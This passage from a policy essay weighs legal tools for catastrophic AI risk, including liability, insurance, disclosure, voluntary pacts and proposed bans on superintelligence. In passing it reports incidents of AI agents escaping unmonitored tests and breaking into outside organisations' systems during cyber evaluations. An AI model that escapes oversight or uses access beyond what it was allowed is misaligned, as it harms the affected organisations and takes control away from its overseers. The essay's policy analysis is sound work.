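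Smith was right about what developers can know, and later evidence on testing supports him. His objection is strongest against a clause that let developers avoid many of the bill's duties by giving reasonable assurance that a model had no hazardous capability. A committee of the California Assembly later proposed removing that clause. The objection is much weaker against duties on a company's own conduct, such as monitoring its agents, keeping records and reporting what it finds. SB 53 also discourages the empty assurances he feared. It forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, so a company that admits it does not know what its model can do runs little risk of breaking the rule.

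Smith also thought that companies were already trying hard to limit the real risks. That claim looks less convincing after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from tests that the company was not monitoring.

Winter and Bullock, writing before the incident, recommend that governments avoid strict rules for now and spend heavily on preparing to regulate. Governments would hire experts, require companies to report on their models, and pay for testing. They argue that even if a measure had a 95% chance of being useless, the stakes would justify the money. This reasoning could justify almost any programme, but they apply it only to measures that impose little burden on developers. They also decline to recommend broader emergency powers, because a government could use them to punish companies it dislikes.

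Winter and Bullock's plan would leave officials much better informed, but not necessarily able to act. If Congress waits for clear evidence of danger before it creates a power to stop a model, it will have to pass that law during the emergency. Winter and Bullock themselves describe how rarely Congress passes legislation and warn that building a competent regulator takes years.

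## Would liability, disclosure or a ban work better?

A safety shield regime depends on a skilled regulator. Some critics propose simpler tools: making developers pay for the harm they cause, making them publish what they know, or banning the most dangerous systems. Others want no new law on frontier AI.

### Liability

Courts can hold a developer liable without a new agency or a list of dangers. Tort law, which covers compensation for wrongs, already requires everyone in common-law countries to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property, as the legal affairs site Lawfare explains. A developer that fails to take such care is negligent, even if no legislator foresaw how the harm would happen.

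Following industry practice is not always a defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat that lacked a working radio receiver. Tugs commonly lacked one, but the court still found a breach of duty after comparing the price of a receiver with the value of the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a developer that ran agents without monitors could not excuse itself by showing that its rivals did the same.

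The Future of Life Institute's model bill proposes strict liability, under which victims do not have to prove that the company was careless. Strict liability also gives the developer a reason to look for precautions that no court has heard of, but courts still cannot collect more than the company has. In the earlier example, a company worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of a $1 trillion disaster. A precaution that halved that risk would be worth $5 billion to society. The table shows how much a company that cared only about money would pay for it, assuming that courts would accept the precaution as reasonable care.

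| Rule | Expected payout without the precaution | Expected payout with it | Most the company would spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| Negligence | $1 billion | Nothing | $1 billion |
| Strict liability, if the company could pay in full | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |

Negligence works better than strict liability here because taking the precaution frees the company from all liability. But the company would still refuse to spend $3 billion on it.

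*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, an Oxford report, recommends wider use of punitive damages for catastrophic risks that nobody can insure. In principle, a court could add them after a small accident, while the company can still pay. If one in every 1,000 such accidents would lead to a $1 trillion catastrophe, each accident should cost the developer an extra $1 billion. But if the accident did only $10 million of damage, the punitive award would be 100 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court has indicated that awards of more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional.

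Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal for company-based coverage, worries about too much liability. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, on his blog Hyperdimensional, he notes that the law limited liability for many innovative technologies, including rocket launches and Covid vaccines. America also largely avoided holding railways, electricity companies and internet providers liable for their customers' misuse, he writes in *Where We Are Headed (Part II)* on the same blog, and he thinks AI developers need similar protection. He would still hold a company liable if a model escaped during internal testing and harmed people, which is close to what happened in July.

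His approach would weaken the financial reason to stop a terrorist from using a chatbot, which is one of the main purposes of safeguards. Nuclear operators get less protection because, according to Kierans and colleagues, they remain liable for harm caused by third parties if their own security was inadequate.

### What insurance could add

An insurer can make a company more careful before anything goes wrong. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, says insurers usually do this by requiring safety standards, auditing clients, charging safer ones less, and refusing claims after gross negligence. It also asks whether these methods reduce harm. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for mandatory insurance over auditors whom developers choose and pay. An auditor can profit from being lenient, whereas a lenient insurer has to pay the claims. But an insurer has less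 incentive to be strict when a disaster would bankrupt it as well.

Pricing the insurance is a serious problem. In the invented biological example earlier, a safeguarded model added between 0.0001 and 0.01 catastrophes a year, depending on the baseline. The break-even annual premium for $10 billion of cover would therefore range from $1 million to $100 million. The insurer could still offer a 90% discount for safeguards that remove 90% of the added risk, because that percentage does not depend on the baseline.

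Insurers appear ready to exclude some or all uses of AI when companies next renew their general liability policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. The ALI Adviser's *insurability and liability for ai caused harms* objects that strict liability would make people who already insure themselves against injury pay for cover again through higher prices. This double payment matters more for ordinary accidents than for catastrophes, which neither personal insurance nor a company's liability policy could cover in full.

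A government could require developers to pay before any disaster happens. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory disaster insurance programme with a fee for each training run, based on "effective compute", which usually means training compute adjusted for better algorithms. The government would already have the fee if the company later went bankrupt. But if the fee depended on compute alone, careful and careless developers would pay the same for runs of equal size.

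Catastrophe bonds offer another source of money. Investors lend it and lose it if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests a surcharge for each developer based on its safety practices. An independent party would have to rate those practices, so the bonds would need many of the same evaluators as a safety shield regime.

American nuclear law shows the limits of insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits liability for an accident to the insurance available to the industry, according to Kierans and colleagues. Victims should get some money quickly, but the operator isn't liable for damage above the cap, so it has no financial reason to prevent that damage.

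### Should compliance protect a developer?

Some legislators would protect developers that follow the rules. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would free a developer from liability for "critical harms" if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report, followed the protocol before release, and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that met these conditions would not be liable even if its carelessness caused the harm.

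A critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage, caused by certain weapons or by autonomous conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. The threshold has the strange result that a developer might have to pay for an autonomous cyberattack that did $900 million of damage but not for one that did $1.1 billion.

A shield gives companies a reason to accept oversight and makes their costs more predictable. It would be more defensible if companies had to do something difficult to earn it. SB 3444 mainly requires high-level summaries of a company's own procedures and sets no minimum level of safety.

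Amodei rejects such a bargain. In the November essay that Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability, and that they should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, though he also thinks liability alone is not enough. AI Frontiers reports that Connecticut will test a compromise in which approval from an independent organisation helps a company in court but does not fully shield it. This seems the better approach, since a court can give credit for real precautions and still penalise carelessness that the certifier missed.

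### Disclosure and voluntary promises

A disclosure law is cheap to run because no official has to decide whether a model is safe. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft federal version, would require companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years to publish a safety framework with thresholds and criteria for stopping training or deployment. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the duty to publish. Unlike California's list of critical incidents, Ball's includes thefts of unreleased weights in which nobody is hurt.

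The draft favours tort law over licensing, so published frameworks would support lawsuits instead of replacing them. But each company would choose its own thresholds. For three years, the draft would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in four areas. One is disclosure of a system's capabilities or safety assessments, so the draft could displace parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

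The White House accord of 29 September 2026 relies only on promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and the Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An opinion article in Common Dreams calls the accord laughable because it is voluntary and nonbinding. A supporter could reply that six companies agreed to it while Congress was still arguing. A voluntary standard might also matter in court, because judges can use it to decide what reasonable care requires, according to Kierans and colleagues. Failing to hire an auditor could therefore count against a signatory in a jury trial.

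Voluntary agreements may also break competition law, as Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) warn companies in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*. If rivals agree to slow down together, a court might treat this as an unlawful agreement to limit supply. A statute that imposed the same delay would avoid this problem.

There is only limited evidence that publication changes what AI companies do. The best example may be from July, when OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in prompted Anthropic to review its own cyber tests, and Anthropic found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, according to the legal news service Mondaq (2026). Amodei describes a slower effect in his November essay. He says that some recruits choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, and that when they tell this to the companies they turned down, those companies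 become more interested in the practice. He has an interest in telling this story, but the mechanism is plausible.

Other evidence on disclosure is less encouraging. Anthropic responded to California's publication duty with a separate framework that critics consider weaker than its main policy. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of software packages, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks uncertainty about what the EU duty covers may be partly to blame.

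California's law has been in force for less than a year, and it covers most of the leading American developers, which leaves no good comparison group. The pollution audits in Gujarat had one, and plants there cut their emissions when auditors began reporting honestly. However, the audit reports went to a regulator that could punish the plants, so the result is better evidence for disclosure backed by enforcement than for disclosure alone.

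### Banning superintelligence

Supporters of a ban doubt that anyone can check a superintelligent system well enough to approve it. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, told the British parliament that nobody knows how to keep such a system under human control. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, endorsed a proposed American ban and said the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

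Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed that ban in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent prohibition and a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process. A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could face a "corporate death penalty", which means forced dissolution, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

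In Britain the same month, Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the non-profit ControlAI drafted. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, says the bill would create new criminal offences and require the government to seek a global ban.

The bills define superintelligence in quite different ways.

| Text | What it would ban | What someone would have to establish |
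|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's summary | A system that can "match or exceed" humans across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to; or one able to disempower humanity | Which humans and tasks count, and what a small modification could add |
| Wording reported on 23 September | A system that exceeds humans "across most domains", or could destroy or disempower humanity | Which domains count, and whether the system beats humans in most of them |
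| British bill | A system that can seriously damage national security because it could neutralise or get round the authorities | Whether the authorities could still stop it |

The "match or exceed" definition might cover products already on sale. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders announced his bill on the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the company's president said could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. The later wording, quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, is narrower but still leaves unclear which humans a model should be compared with. If an agency tested a model in 100 domains and it beat the average adult in 70 and the best expert in 20, it would be illegal under the average-adult standard but legal under the best-expert standard.

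The British definition is based on the danger a system poses rather than on a comparison with human minds. This suits the bill's purpose, but nobody can safely test whether a model could defeat the police and the army. A specialised hacking system might also qualify, even if it were worse than a child at most other tasks.

A ban would therefore still need much of a safety shield regime, including testing and thresholds. The tests and thresholds may even need to be better under a ban, because a developer that discovers after training that its model is superintelligent has already built what the law forbids. Officials would need a warning sign they can measure earlier. The British bill would monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources or inputs that could help someone build such a system. The American bill would have its new agency monitor frontier models for dangerous capabilities and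 would require federal officials to approve advanced systems before deployment.

A temporary pause is simpler to enforce. If nobody may train a model with more than a fixed amount of compute, officials can measure compute instead of judging each model. But the limit would go out of date as algorithms improved.

Supporters can answer that the line need not be exact if it is set far below the point of danger. That is a reasonable response to poor measurement, because allowing the wrong system could be much worse than forbidding a harmless one. But a cautious line would prohibit a greater number of useful models, and the American bill would impose very severe penalties on people who crossed it.

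Neither bill is likely to become law soon. Pinsent Masons notes that British bills from individual MPs rarely pass. The Los Angeles Times reported that the American bill faced long odds in the Republican Congress, and although Democrats take control in January 2027, Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". National laws also have limited reach. Mondaq reports that the British government rejected a proposed emergency power to switch off AI systems partly because blocking access in Britain would not stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing them. Both bills address this by making international agreement a goal of national policy.

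### The case for no new frontier law

Competition with China is a common objection to slowing AI development. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes the argument that if only American companies paused, Chinese ones would catch up and overtake them, and the danger would come from Chinese models instead. Amodei opposes a full pause partly for this reason. Common Dreams reports that he also cites the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely.

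How much the argument matters depends on the rule. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead. A complete pause would use up that lead in eight months. A 60-day wait that stretched each 180-day development cycle to 240 days would slow them to three-quarters of their old speed, so they would lose three months of their lead each year. The lead would then last more than two and a half years. A publication duty would hardly affect the lead. Chinese companies might also progress more slowly if they had fewer new American models to copy.

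The opinion article in Common Dreams argues that countries can solve this kind of problem through agreements with inspections, as they did with nuclear weapons. It notes that only a handful of factories make the most advanced chips. But it reports that after his September summit with President Xi Jinping, Trump agreed only to a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

Delay would also postpone medical and scientific benefits. This is a much stronger objection to an indefinite pause than to requirements for monitoring or incident reports.

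New rules can also protect the largest companies. AI researcher Yann LeCun and former White House adviser David Sacks have accused Anthropic of spreading fear to influence regulation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. Anthropic denies the accusation. LeCun says the resulting rules would mainly hurt open models. Charlie Bullock of LawAI makes nearly the opposite criticism, that the only federal bill Anthropic has promoted would have limited the government's power over its models.

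Fixed costs favour large companies. The $3.5 million a year estimated earlier for evaluation staff is 0.7% of revenue for a company earning $500 million but less than 0.02% for one earning $20 billion. Revenue thresholds protect the smallest companies, and a levy based on revenue would spread the cost more fairly.

We lack good estimates of the total cost of frontier safety rules. The $600 billion figure comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that opposes a patchwork of state laws, and it covers state AI regulation in general. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Mapping AI Policy* that state AI bills cover subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decisions and rogue systems. Most of the cost of such a mix of laws would not come from preventing catastrophes. Developers could supply better figures, but they also have a stake in the result.

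### What one expert panel thought

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, asked 24 US-based experts to assess 11 categories of legal and policy measures. It used the Delphi method: the experts gave their views over three rounds in January and February 2025 and could revise them after seeing the group's answers.

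The experts were unsure whether most of the categories were desirable or feasible, and they grew more sceptical about feasibility by the end. They rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as most promising. They gave the worst ratings to mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. They thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years.

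These ratings don't reliably show which measure would prevent the most harm, because a powerful measure can score badly if Congress seems unlikely to pass it. The specialists Uuk and colleagues surveyed favoured third-party audits, but the survey assumed good implementation, so its results don't contradict RAND's. RAND's panel was also small, and it met before any American state had enacted a frontier safety law and well before the incidents of 2026. Illinois has since adopted mandatory audits, one of the options the panel rated lowest.

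### Which options fit together

Disclosure supports liability, because incident reports and published promises give victims evidence. But liability can also discourage disclosure, since a company that expects lawsuits may write down less. Romanosky and colleagues suggest structured disclosure programmes and legal safe harbours for researchers. These would protect people who look for dangers and report them, but need not protect the company that caused the harm.

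| Combination | Compatible? | Condition or conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Safety duties before use, plus ordinary liability | Yes | Compliance should count as evidence of care, not as a complete defence |
| Safety duties before use, plus compulsory insurance | Yes | Insurers need access to evaluators' findings |
| Voluntary promises, plus binding rules | Yes | Companies must be free to promise more than the law requires |
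| Disclosure, plus a broad liability shield | Poorly | Victims learn what went wrong but may be unable to claim |
| A light federal law, plus stronger state laws | Only without broad pre-emption | Ball's draft would block some new state duties for three years |
| A ban on superintelligence, plus approval of weaker models | Yes | Officials need a workable line between the two |
| A permanent ban and case-by-case approval for the same model | No | Approval assumes that some evidence could justify using it |

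The last conflict is over whether a developer can prove its model safe enough. Licensing depends on this being possible, but many supporters of a ban think no available test could prove it for a superintelligent system. Both sides could still agree on monitoring, incident reports and strict security for models short of superintelligence.
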